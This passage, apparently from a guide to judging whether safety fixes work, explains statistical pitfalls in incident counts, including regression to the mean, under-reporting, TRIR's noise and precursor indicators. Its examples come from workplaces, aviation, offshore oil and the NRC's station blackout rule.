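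The correction depends on how alike the peers are. If they were more alike, with a shape of 20, the expected count would be five, because the junction would be much more likely to have been unlucky. A longer record makes the correction smaller. If the junction had averaged 10 crashes a year for three years, with a shape of 2, we would expect about nine a year to continue.

Empirical Bayes removes a bias but not the noise. In the original example, the junction still has about a 17% chance of four or fewer crashes next year if nobody changes it. The method also needs many similar sites. A highway authority may have thousands of junctions to compare, but a regulator with a few dozen offshore platforms, all built differently, has little basis for a peer average.

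### What better study designs add

Besides regression to the mean, a before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changed over the same period. Researchers have several ways to account for such changes.

The simplest method is to use a *comparison group* of similar sites that didn't get the fix. Suppose spills fell from eight to four at a depot with new hoses, and from 80 to 60 at ten sister depots with old ones. Something besides the hoses was evidently reducing spills. With the same 25% fall, the first depot would have gone from eight to six without new hoses, so their estimated effect is a cut of a third, not a half. The comparison group should be large, because chance affects its count too. The estimate will be wrong if spills in the two groups were already following different trends, if the sister depots copied the fix without the evaluators knowing, or if the company chose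 the first depot because it had just had a bad year.

Sometimes there is no comparison group, for example because a new rule applies to every site from the same day. Researchers can then use an *interrupted time series*, in which they estimate the trend before the fix and check whether later counts depart from it. For example, a depot might have 12, 11, 10 and 9 spills in the four years before a fix and 8, 7, 6 and 5 in the four years after. The average fell by 38%, but spills were already falling by one a year and continued at the same rate. Real counts are much noisier, so researchers need a lot of them to estimate a trend. The design also can't separate the effect of the fix from that of anything else that happened at the same time. This is a serious weakness after a major accident, when a company may bring in new equipment, new managers and a new reporting form within weeks.

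Large organisations can rarely install a fix everywhere at once, but they can use the delay to test whether it works. In a *staggered introduction*, ten depots might get their new hoses one month apart. If spills drop at each depot soon after its own hoses arrive, the weather is an unlikely explanation, because it would have affected all ten depots together. The weekly mileage that NHTSA requested from Tesla, split between cars with and without the Autopilot update, could have supported a comparison of this kind. The comparison becomes unreliable if managers send the fix to the worst depots first, since those depots would probably have improved anyway. The results are also harder to interpret if the fix takes longer to work than the gap between installations.

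*Randomisation*, such as a lottery to decide which depots get the hoses, makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Regression to the mean then affects both groups equally and cancels out when they are compared.

Even if a lottery decides which depots get the fix, the group without it needs about 46 expected incidents for the trial to detect a halving of the incident rate. If each depot has a serious fire once every 20 years, 46 fires take 920 depot-years, so the company would need 184 depots in each group for five years. Trials can also fail because depots in different groups share equipment, or because staff who know they have the new hoses report spills differently. Managers may refuse to withhold a fix they believe in, though a lottery for which depots get it first can sometimes meet that objection.

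For incidents so rare that most years have none, safety staff can chart the time between one incident and the next. They can update the chart without waiting for the end of the year, and lengthening gaps are an early sign of improvement. If incidents happen every 100 days on average and that rate doesn't change, about 5% of gaps will last more than 300 days. A gap that long will eventually appear on any chart, so a common convention is to react only to a gap so long that it would have about a 1 in 740 chance of occurring if the rate hadn't changed, which in this case is 661 days.

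Such a strict limit makes the chart slow to detect an improvement. If a fix doubled the average gap to 200 days, only about 4% of gaps would pass 661 days, and it would take about 15 years on average for one to appear. Methods that add up the evidence from successive gaps are faster, but they still depend on the same few incidents. The chart also becomes unreliable if activity changes, so a depot should plot the number of tanker loadings between spills instead of the number of days. A single unreported spill merges two ordinary gaps into a long one that can look like an improvement.

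### A test of the most common injury rate

Many American companies judge their safety programmes by the *total recordable incident rate* (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. A case is generally recordable if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid, or leads to time off or restricted work. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to assess managers. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) argued that nearly all of these uses are invalid.

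The paper's strongest argument is a set of Poisson calculations. A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, but the 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. The paper also compares a firm with seven injuries in 980,000 hours to one with 24 in 6 million hours. Their rates are 1.4 and 0.8, so the larger firm looks almost twice as safe, but the two intervals overlap heavily. The coin-toss method gives a similar answer. If the firms were equally safe, the smaller one would have at least seven of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. To report a TRIR of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, during which it would have about 1,500 injuries.

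The paper's analysis of real data is harder to interpret. Ten construction companies supplied monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. For each company, the researchers fitted several statistical models to the injury rates and kept the one that fitted best. They used repeated resampling and simulation to test how well that model predicted TRIR. They concluded that TRIR is "96% to 98% random" and that predicting future rates reasonably well takes at least 100 months of data.

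The paper explains that the best model predicted the observed TRIR in only 2% to 4% of trials, so the 96% to 98% is the share of trials in which it failed. This is different from the share of variation in injury rates that comes from chance, which is how the paper's own list of findings describes the figure. The paper doesn't say how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, and refers readers to a doctoral thesis by one of its authors, Salas, for the details. If the match had to be nearly exact, a model could fail most of the time even with perfect knowledge of the risk, just as a depot that averages eight spills a year has exactly eight in only 14% of years. The share due to chance also can't be the same for every company, because chance matters less as the number of injuries grows.

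The reported size of the dataset, 3.26 trillion working hours, can't be right either. Over 15 years, that would be about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies. A total of 3.26 billion hours would be plausible, but the original version of the paper, by Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), also has "trillion". That version also gives two figures for the years of data, 17 on its opening page of key points and 15 in its main text. The companies that supplied the data belong to the research alliance whose members funded the study, and clients judge many such companies by their TRIR. None of this affects the Poisson calculations, which don't use the companies' data.

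Hallowell and colleagues advise companies not to use TRIR to measure the effect of a safety programme. They say that doing so takes controlled experiments and data over time, and that most companies change too much in other ways in the time it takes to accumulate enough working hours. This is good advice for most companies but too strong as a general rule. At a TRIR of 1.0, a firm with 4,600 full-time workers expects 46 recordable injuries a year, so it could detect a halving with one year of data before the programme and one year after. A comparison group could help show whether the programme was responsible. To detect a 10% reduction, the same firm would need more than 30 years of data before the programme and more than 30 years after.

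The paper also reports no association between TRIR and deaths. It invited others to test its conclusions, but nobody seems to have published a direct reply. There is some evidence against the finding on deaths, however. A few months before the paper's original version, Yorio and colleagues reported that mines with more injuries in one year were more likely to have a fatal accident the next, after allowing for hours worked. Each extra injury with lost or restricted days was associated with about 2% higher odds of a fatal accident, and each extra near miss with about 3%. Detecting effects this small requires a very large dataset, and theirs included 413 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year. An analysis of data from ten companies could easily miss them, and Hallowell and colleagues don't report how many deaths their data contained.

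Cooper reviewed research on both sides in *Take with a large pinch of salt* and judged it still open whether injury rates are predictive, but he thought misclassified and unreported injuries made the rates unreliable anyway. Hallowell has since contributed to a study that finds some value in injury rates, *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026). It covered 31 utility and construction organisations. Those with lower past injury rates later had better pre-job safety briefings and less exposure to uncontrolled high-energy hazards, such as falls from a height. The study repeats the warning that injury rates need millions of working hours to become stable.

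## How do reporting habits change the measured rate?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that every incident reaches the record. In practice, someone has to notice the incident, recognise it as the kind that the scheme counts, and report it. The *reporting share* is the fraction of true incidents that get this far, so

reported incidents = true incidents × reporting share

Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year and staff report 40% of them. The company introduces a fix and encourages staff to report incidents. The next year it has 70 incidents and staff report 70% of them, so reports rise from 40 to 49. True incidents fell by 30%, but a manager who sees only the reports will think that incidents rose by more than a fifth. Reports can also fall when incidents rise. If incidents rise from 100 to 120 while the share reported falls from 50% to 35%, reports fall from 50 to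 42.

A low reporting share doesn't distort a trend if the share stays the same. At a steady 40%, reports in the first example would have fallen from 40 to 28, which is the correct 30% drop. When the share changes, the trend is wrong, and more data won't correct it. A company a hundred times larger would see reports rise from 4,000 to 4,900, a highly statistically significant increase even though incidents fell.

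A safety fix often changes the share of incidents that people report. If a laboratory trains its electricians to spot wrong drawings, they will probably report more of them. A comparison group doesn't solve this, because the untrained electricians' reporting habits don't change.

### How many incidents go missing

Britain has unusually good evidence on under-reporting. Regulations known as RIDDOR require employers to report deaths at work, certain serious injuries such as amputations, and other injuries that keep an employee from normal work for more than seven days. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, compares these reports with the Labour Force Survey, in which interviewers ask people whether they were hurt at work in the past year. HSE's *Measures of workplace injury* explains that the regulator estimates the share of injuries reported by dividing the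 rate from employers' reports by the survey's rate for injuries that seem to meet the legal criteria. According to HSE's *Data Sources* (2025), employers report around half of the non-fatal injuries they should, while the authorities learn of almost all deaths.

A government minister gave Parliament the same estimate of 50% in Hansard (1989), though the legal criteria have changed since. Researchers at the Royal Liverpool University Hospital interviewed 581 injured workers and found that only 30% of the injuries had been reported, according to EHS Today's *U.K.: Research Points to Injury Underreporting*.

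Figures from the two British sources have recently moved in opposite directions. The first year's figures come from HSE's *Non-fatal injuries at work in Great Britain*, the second year's from HSE's update of that page, and the third year's from Ingham (2026), *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*.

| Year | Workers injured, according to the survey | Injuries reported by employers |
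|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 604,000 | 61,663 |
| 2024/25 | 680,000 | 59,219 |
| 2025/26 | 688,000 | 58,298 |

Most of the gap between the columns is expected, because the survey also counts minor injuries and injuries to self-employed people. In 2024/25, about 124,000 of the survey's injuries led to more than seven days off work, and employers' reports total 48% of that number.

The trends are harder to explain. Over two years, employers' reports fell by 5% while the survey's total rose by 14%. Employers may be reporting a smaller share of injuries, but minor injuries could also have become more common while serious ones became rarer, or the survey total could have risen by chance. In December 2024 the survey's statisticians also changed how they weight the answers, which may account for some of the rise. These figures are a good reason not to treat the 5% fall as progress, but they don't show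 that reporting got worse.

The US national injury survey relies on employers' own records. Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, compared its results for Michigan with other records, including workers' compensation claims. The survey missed 61% of the state's work-related injuries and illnesses, or up to 68% after the researchers allowed for cases missing from all the sources.

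Hospitals seem to miss even more. *Viewpoint*, an article on patient safety in primary care, cites an American study by Classen and colleagues in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of adverse events. It also cites a Swedish study of 113 malpractice claims involving death or serious injury, of which medical officers had reported only 20% to the national authority. Trends are particularly sensitive to changes in reporting when the share reported is this low. If the number of events stays the same, raising the share from 10% to 15% increases reports by half, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases them by only about 6%.

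### What makes the share change

A new legal threshold is the easiest change to spot. Until April 2012, British employers had to report injuries that kept someone off normal work for more than three days. The amending regulations, *2012 No. 199* (2012), raised the threshold to more than seven days. HSE had predicted about 30% fewer reports, or 30,000 a year, according to Personnel Today's *RIDDOR changes will have a positive effect, says HSE* (2012). HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes* puts the drop at around 29% for this type of injury. Reports of major injuries, which were defined separately, showed no discernible change.

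Strictly speaking, a new threshold changes which incidents count, but on a chart it looks just like a fall in the share. A factory that started a safety course in April 2012 could have credited the course with a 29% improvement. It could easily have avoided the mistake, because employers still had to keep their own records of injuries with more than three days off, and the factory could have applied the old threshold to both years. (The new AI incident laws also have thresholds, so the same care will be needed if legislators revise them.)

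Fear of blame lowers the share of incidents that staff report. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that penalising staff for reporting was a major deterrent, along with workload and a lack of feedback. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 practitioners at a hospital in Ontario. When they could solve a safety problem on the spot, most did so and never reported it. They also saw near misses as not worth reporting because nobody had been harmed.

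Bonuses for low counts give people a reason to hide incidents. If a whole crew loses its bonus when one member reports a cut hand, friends as well as managers will press that person not to report it. If the bonus depends on days lost, a manager can keep a case out of the count by giving the injured worker a desk job for a week. Companies that choose contractors by their injury rates give those contractors' managers a similar incentive.

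Organisations can also hide incidents from their own overseers. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated an alleged cover-up of air traffic controllers' errors at Dallas-Fort Worth. The inspector general's office said that the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, had promised in 2005 not to let such errors go unreported, but that its own oversight failed to uncover the practice.

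Simpler reporting forms usually raise the share of incidents that get reported, but not always. When Britain moved almost all employer reporting online in 2011, HSE found that the overall numbers stayed consistent with the old system. However, employers now chose from simplified lists, which may have changed how some accidents were coded. Total injuries can therefore be compared fairly safely across that year, but the count for one type of accident might have jumped without any change in the accidents themselves.

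Publicity after a disaster raises the share of incidents that get reported, because staff look harder for similar problems and managers are more willing to hear about them. Reports therefore peak just as the organisation introduces its fix, then fall over the next year or two as attention fades. Even without regression to the mean, a useless fix would appear to work.

Better detection can make safety look worse. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, reported controller errors that let two aircraft fly closer together than the rules allow rose by more than 50%. The FAA attributed most of the increase to the voluntary and automated reporting it had just introduced. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) concluded that part of the increase was real.

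The DOT Office of Inspector General reasonably argued that the share of events recorded at the centres handling high-altitude traffic should have changed little, because they had used automatic detection for years. It found that their count still rose 39%, from 353 to 489, which is far too much to be due to chance. This doesn't tell us how much of the increase elsewhere was real, since towers and airport approach facilities do different work. Controllers at the high-altitude centres could also use the new voluntary scheme. The FAA could not settle the question because it had no accurate baseline for the number of such events.

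### Why the latest month looks safest

Even incidents that people eventually report may be missing from recent counts. Suppose a company eventually records 100 incidents for every month. Staff report 60 of them in the month they happen, 25 one month later, 10 two months later and 5 three months later. At the end of June, the record will show 100 incidents for March, 95 for April, 85 for May and 60 for June. A manager who introduced a fix in May could mistake this for evidence that it worked, although nothing has improved. By the end of July, June's count will have risen to 85, and July, with 60, will look like the safest month.

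To account for late reports, analysts can compare months after the same amount of time, such as June's count at the end of June with May's count at the end of May. They can also divide each count by the proportion of reports that normally arrive by then. If June has 60 reports at the end of the month, and 60% normally arrive by then, dividing 60 by 0.6 gives the correct total of 100.

The second method is faster but depends on the delays staying the same. If a new form gets 80 of June's incidents recorded by the end of the month, dividing by 0.6 gives 133, and the company will mistake faster reporting for a surge in incidents. Legal changes can affect delays too. The 2012 British amendment gave employers 15 days to report instead of 10, and some of the 40 employers HSE interviewed about the changes worried that people would forget to report or give reports less priority.

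Late reports distort counts for short periods more than annual totals. They typically raise Britain's provisional annual totals for non-fatal injuries by only 1% to 2%, so they hardly affect a yearly comparison. But a monthly chart, or a review held a few weeks after a fix, can badly undercount recent incidents.

### How to correct for the share

Before collecting any new data, an evaluator can work out how far the share of incidents that get reported would have to fall to explain the whole improvement. If the share starts at 50% and reports drop by 30%, a fall to 35% would be enough, which could easily happen under a new bonus scheme. If reports drop by 90%, the share would have to fall to 5%, which people on the site would probably notice.

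Evaluators can also count only events of a fixed severity that are hard to hide, such as deaths, but this leaves far fewer events to count. HSE recorded 126 worker deaths in Great Britain in 2025/26. By the calculation in the previous section, evaluators would need nearly two years of national data both before and after a change to have a good chance of detecting a 25% reduction. A single company has too few deaths to detect one. Deaths also depend partly on luck and medical care, and a fix that prevents many minor injuries may have no effect on them.

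Automatic recording doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. An airline can download data from every flight and count the landings in which the aircraft descended too fast. But the software finds only the events engineers have programmed it to detect, and the count will rise if they tighten the limit or equip more aircraft. A newer FAA system extended automatic detection to towers and approach facilities, according to AIN's *DOT Report* (2013), so the number of known events there was bound to rise.

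The best precaution is to run the old and new methods side by side for a while. If the old one finds 40 events and the new one finds 60 in the same months, the organisation can multiply its earlier counts by 1.5 to make them roughly comparable, assuming the ratio was the same in the past. AI developers will need to do something similar when they extend monitoring to more of their agents' work.

Independent surveys like Britain's can measure the share directly, but people forget injuries or disagree about what counts as one. The British survey covers about 31,000 households a quarter, but response rates have been falling and HSE's questions are included in only one quarter a year. If each household has about one worker, roughly 640 of those workers will have been injured, and fewer than 120 of them will have been off work for more than seven days. Chance alone could change that last number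 by about 18% either way, so the 48% calculated earlier could be anything from about 40% to 58%. A single year's survey therefore can't detect a modest change in the share.

A large survey can also produce unreliable rates. NASA interviewed airline and private pilots for years to track safety incidents, but a review concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

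In 2012 HSE took a sample of employers' injury reports and asked the injured people for their own accounts. This method can show whether the reports were accurate, but it can't find injuries that employers never reported. To find those, auditors have to start from other records, such as first-aid logs, sick pay or insurance claims. The Swedish study started from malpractice claims, though cases in which a patient makes a claim may not be typical.

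If two sources are available, it is possible to estimate how many incidents both of them missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. Suppose staff report 40 incidents in a year, and auditors who know nothing of those reports find 50 in the medical records. Twenty incidents are on both lists. Staff therefore reported 20 of the auditors' 50, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all incidents, the total must be 40/0.4 = 100. In general,

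estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

Suppose that the next year staff report 49 incidents, auditors find 40, and 28 are on both lists. The estimated total is 49 × 40 / 28 = 70. The estimates therefore show the fall from 100 to 70 in the example at the start of the section, even though the number of reports rose.

The estimate is quite uncertain with numbers this small. The 95% range is roughly 76 to 121 incidents for the first year and 61 to 79 for the second. The fall is no longer statistically significant after accounting for chance variation in the number of incidents.

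The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, which is often wrong. A serious injury is more likely than a small cut to appear in both the medical records and the staff reports, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Missed matches, such as those caused by misspelt names, shrink the overlap and make the total too high. The estimate can still give a useful trend if these errors stay about the same from year to year, which is a weaker assumption than a constant reporting share.

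### Why confidential reporting is bad for statistics

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report things that went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the system as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. NASA removes the names of people and companies, and the FAA agrees not to use qualifying reports for discipline (NASA, 2021). Without these protections, investigators would never hear about many mistakes, particularly those noticed only by the person who made them.

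The protections for people who report to NASA also make the numbers hard to use. NASA warns database users that they can't infer how common a problem is from the number of reports. At best, the reports set a lower limit on how often it happened. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty, so they have more reason to report when they think someone else saw the mistake. Reports could therefore increase because controllers started watching more closely. NASA also removes identifying details, so outside researchers can't easily match reports to other records, which rules out the capture-recapture method.

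A successful reporting scheme also raises the share of incidents that get reported, so its count goes up. In *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*, the air traffic controllers' union NATCA welcomed the large increase in reports to the FAA's voluntary scheme. The union may well be right that the reports helped the FAA find problems. But if an organisation treats more reports as a sign of openness and fewer as a sign of safety, it will interpret any result as good news. It should decide whether it expects reports to rise or fall, and why, before it sees the numbers.

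In *The problem with incident reporting*, a 2016 critique of hospital practice, Macrae argued that counts of reported incidents are a particularly poor measure of safety. Fewer reports of a problem could mean that it became rarer, or that staff got used to it, grew tired of reporting it or stopped noticing it. He wanted hospitals to treat each report as a prompt to investigate, as airlines do, instead of collecting huge numbers of them. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the English and Welsh national system, and he suggested that hospitals could count common falls better in other ways. Publicising a hazard also biases the count, because more people notice the hazard and report it, but an airline may welcome those reports for the useful details they contain.

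*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply from a research group that had analysed over 50,000 primary care reports, agreed that simply aiming for more reports was not desirable, but saw value in targeting particular professions. That would be a sensible way to learn about neglected hazards, but it would also change the share of incidents reported in those professions alone. An organisation that wants both the lessons and a trend therefore needs two systems. It can keep the confidential reports for finding problems and measure the trend separately, for example by having auditors search a random sample of medical records each year, using the same sample size and method.

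## What can be measured when accidents are too rare to count?

Even perfect reporting can't show a trend in events that almost never happen. Engineers therefore count *precursors*, which are events or faults that could have been one step towards a serious accident, such as a gas leak that did not ignite or a backup generator that would not have started if needed. They also test the condition of safeguards, for example by recording how often shutdown valves fail to close.

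Both are much more common than disasters, so a few years may produce enough to analyse. But like any leading indicator, they are useful only if linked to later accidents.

### The injury rate at Texas City

In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge *process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Because injury rates had improved, BP wrongly concluded that process safety was acceptable.

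Better gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling. Even with hundreds of millions of working hours and perfect reporting, the injury rate would not have measured the risk of an overfill.

Chemical Safety Board investigators found more relevant evidence. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. BP had not investigated these events. But the investigators knew which stack had exploded, while a manager in 2004 would have had to pick it out from all the other equipment with a history of trouble.

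Injury rates may be more informative where minor injuries and deaths have similar causes. This could explain why Yorio and colleagues found a small link between the two in mines, where the same kind of vehicle accident can bruise one worker and kill another.

### Four tiers of warning

The Baker panel and the Chemical Safety Board recommended better measures of process safety for the whole industry. Their recommendations helped prompt a new set of indicators from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineers' group, according to its *Process Safety Metrics*. The American Petroleum Institute's standard for refineries and petrochemical plants, API RP 754, sorts indicators into four tiers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016) describes the tiers as a pyramid with the most serious events at the top. The examples below are for a plant with a pressurised solvent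 tank.

| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major process safety incidents | A pipe bursts and several tonnes of solvent catch fire |
| 2 | Less severe incidents | A joint leaks a smaller amount of solvent and nobody is hurt |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure in the tank reaches its limit and the relief valve opens as designed |
| 4 | Poor operating discipline | The relief valve's inspection is three months overdue |

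The standard defines Tiers 1 and 2 precisely enough to compare companies, while each site largely chooses its own measures for Tiers 3 and 4. A Tier 3 event, such as a relief valve opening, shows that the valve worked but that whatever was supposed to control the pressure failed.

AIChE suggests that an increase in small events might mean a larger one is imminent, but that depends on whether the small and large events share a cause. At the chemical plant in the first section, most vapour releases came from hose couplings, but the main threat to the tank was a faulty cooling controller. New couplings would have greatly reduced the number of small releases without making the tank any less likely to burst. If the plant had tracked pressure surges separately from coupling leaks, it could have avoided mistaking fewer releases for a safer tank.

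### Norway's offshore survey

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, tracks the whole industry in an annual survey called RNNP. It began in 1999, when people in the industry disagreed about how a major reorganisation was affecting safety. Havtil (2026) counted 32 near misses that could have become major accidents in 2025, excluding helicopter incidents. (Its press release gives 34.) The count peaked at 120 in 2002 and has been stable since 2013.

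A drop from 120 to 32 is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller changes would still be hard to detect. Norway would need about seven years of records before a new rule and at least five years after it to have a good chance of detecting a 25% reduction, based on the calculation in the section on rare events.

A simple count gives a small leak the same importance as a near-blowout. Havtil therefore also weights each near miss by how many people it could have killed. For gas and oil leaks, the weight is roughly proportional to the leak rate. Experts individually assess especially serious events, such as one in 2025 when water and gas surged up through a drill floor and gas spread to several parts of the installation. Havtil adds up the weights, divides the total by working hours and scales the results so that 2005 equals 100.

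Weighting brings the total closer to the risk of a disaster but makes it much noisier. Suppose a year has 30 small leaks with a weight of 1 and one serious event with a weight of 50. The total is 80, and most of it comes from a single event that might easily not have happened. For weights w, the total varies by chance about as much as a simple count of

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 80² / (30 + 2,500) = 2.5 incidents

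although there were 31. Havtil sensibly uses a three-year average and pays more attention to the long-term trend, which is downward but has levelled off recently. It interprets the trend as a sign that companies manage risk better. This is plausible, but the survey has no comparison group, so it can't show which changes were responsible.

Companies also report how often their safeguards fail in routine tests. These are the average failure rates across installations:

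| Safeguard | 2025 | Long-term average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Shutdown valves on risers (pipes up from the seabed) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves, which release pressure in an emergency | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Deluge valves, which supply water to fight fires | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% |

Test results are direct evidence of whether equipment functions. They are more informative for the country than for one installation, because the average installation tested its riser valves only 19 times in 2025. A single failure would give it a failure rate of 5%, five times the norm, while 19 successes would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 15%.

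Indicators can also conflict. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025 and was the highest since 2015, although the safety-critical part fell somewhat. More than 40% of workers thought poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe, according to Havtil, though their answers were slightly more favorable than in 2023. Havtil acknowledges that these results are difficult to combine into one conclusion.

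### A probability for every precursor

The NRC rates precursors at US nuclear plants on a common scale. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen every event report that plants must submit and use computer models to estimate how close the more serious events came to damaging a reactor core.

If something has actually gone wrong, such as a loss of power from the grid, the staff calculate the *conditional core damage probability*. This is the chance of core damage given what had already happened. For example, suppose a storm cuts off a plant with two diesel generators, each with a 5% chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that the crew can't restore power or cool the core in time. The conditional probability is then

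0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025

or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. If one diesel was already broken, the probability rises to 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻³. The NRC calls an event with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ an important precursor and one of at least 10⁻³ a significant precursor, so the broken diesel would move the storm up a category. Real models include more safeguards, as well as faults that can disable several of them at once.

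If equipment was broken but wasn't needed during that time, NRC staff calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. The threshold for a precursor is an increase of 10⁻⁶. The NRC's 2024 list includes a diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania that was out of service for 96 days. If such a fault raised the risk of core damage by 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, it would add about 5 × 10⁻⁶ over 96 days. The generator appears twice in the list because the NRC assesses each of the plant's two reactors separately.

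These scores help the NRC decide which events deserve attention, but they are weaker evidence about whether a fix worked. If the plant in the first example added a third diesel, the same storm would score 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the original. That reduction would come from the model's assumptions about the new diesel, not from an observed drop in accidents.

### Did the station blackout rule work?

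A reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down, and most plants need electricity to keep cooling it. A *station blackout* is the loss of both grid power and the plant's emergency generators. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule that required every plant to be able to cool its core through a blackout of a specified length. The length was four or eight hours, depending on how many backup sources the plant had, how reliable they were, how often it lost grid power and how quickly that power was likely to return. Operators also had to keep their emergency generators reliable, train staff to restore power and modify equipment if necessary.

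This was the first rule the NRC reviewed in a later programme to check whether its regulations had achieved what it wanted. The NRC staff's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*, completed in 2000 and published in 2003, compared the expectations recorded in the 1980s with the outcomes.

| Measure | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in modelled core damage frequency, per reactor-year | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
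| Plants with new procedures and training | 100 | 108 |
| Plants that modified equipment | 39 | 72 |
| Radiation dose avoided, added up over everyone exposed (person-rem) | 145,000 | 178,000 |
| Cost | $61.5 million | $237 million |

The costs were almost four times the estimate because operators installed 19 additional power supplies that the NRC had not anticipated. The extra generators also let plants run longer while they repaired a diesel, a benefit the NRC valued at $50 million. After subtracting this from the costs, the NRC calculated that the rule avoided 954 person-rem per million dollars, within its expected range of 700 to 5,000. An earlier NRC calculation using a different method gave only 211.

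The core damage frequencies are all modelled. The average risk of core damage from a blackout fell from 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that is a fall from about one accident every 240 years to one every 1,000 years. By the rule of three, those reactors would have to run for about 700 years without such an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk had fallen at all.

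The before and after figures also came from different calculations. For the before figure, the NRC combined plant characteristics with risk studies from around 1985 and assumed that every plant could cope with a blackout for at least two hours. The after figure came from operators' own risk assessments from the early 1990s. Some of the reduction may therefore be due to the change in method. For eight plants, the operators' assessments may also have underestimated how often the plant would lose grid power by a factor of 2 to 39, and the risk of a blackout rises in proportion to that frequency.

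Better evidence comes from plants that ran the same risk model with and without a particular change. An extra generator at Arkansas Nuclear One's second reactor reduced the reactor's total modelled risk of core damage by 43% to 47%. At Monticello, a procedure for switching off less important equipment to save the batteries reduced that risk by 17%. These results still depend on the models, but the change in modelling method can't explain them.

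The fix also seems to have helped in one real emergency. Before Hurricane Andrew struck in August 1992, the Turkey Point plant in Florida had added two diesel generators because of the rule. Water damage made five older backup generators unavailable, and about three and a half days into the storm, one of the plant's original emergency diesels stopped for two and a half hours. The NRC calculated that without the new diesels, the only emergency diesel left would have been 19% overloaded and would most likely have failed too.

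### How good was the evidence on the diesels?

The NRC could measure the diesels' reliability directly. Before the rule, 11 of 78 plants surveyed had an average diesel reliability below 0.95, meaning that more than one attempt in 20 failed. Two of them were below 0.90. In the later data, 3 of 102 plants were below 0.95, and none was below 0.90.

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this favourable less than 1% of the time. But the later estimates used empirical Bayes methods, which pull unusual plants towards the industry average, so fewer plants would appear below 0.95 even if their diesels were no better. The studies behind those estimates also found no yearly trend in diesel performance between 1987 and 1998, when plants implemented the rule. Some of the apparent improvement may have come before 1987 or from the different method.

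Diesels were less dependable once maintenance was counted, because a diesel that mechanics have taken apart can't start in an emergency. One that starts and runs on 98.5% of attempts but is out for maintenance 3% of the time will be available and work only about 95.5% of the time. Of the 44 plants that had committed to a reliability of 0.975, about 36 achieved it if the calculation left out maintenance done while the reactor was running, but only eight did if it included that maintenance. (The evaluation contradicts itself on whether its figure of 3 in 102 includes maintenance.) The NRC estimated that a fall in reliability from 0.975 to 0.95 could raise the risk of core damage by at least 1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year at about 60 plants, which is nearly a third of the average reduction in risk from the rule.

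Routine tests may also have been too easy. The NRC followed up two of the three plants with low reliability and found that their diesels had succeeded in at least 99% of their last 100 tests and unplanned starts. Reliability was five to seven percentage points lower when the NRC counted only tests and demands that resembled a real emergency. (An AI developer's evaluations can differ from real use in a similar way.)

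Some operators and NRC inspectors treated a diesel as meeting its reliability target if it had fewer failures than a *trigger value*, the number that an industry group had proposed as a signal for action. Suppose the target is 0.975 and the trigger is five failures in 100 starts. A diesel that fails 5% of the time, twice the permitted rate, would have a 44% chance of staying below the trigger. Staying below it is therefore weak evidence that a diesel meets its target, although reaching it is a strong sign of a problem.

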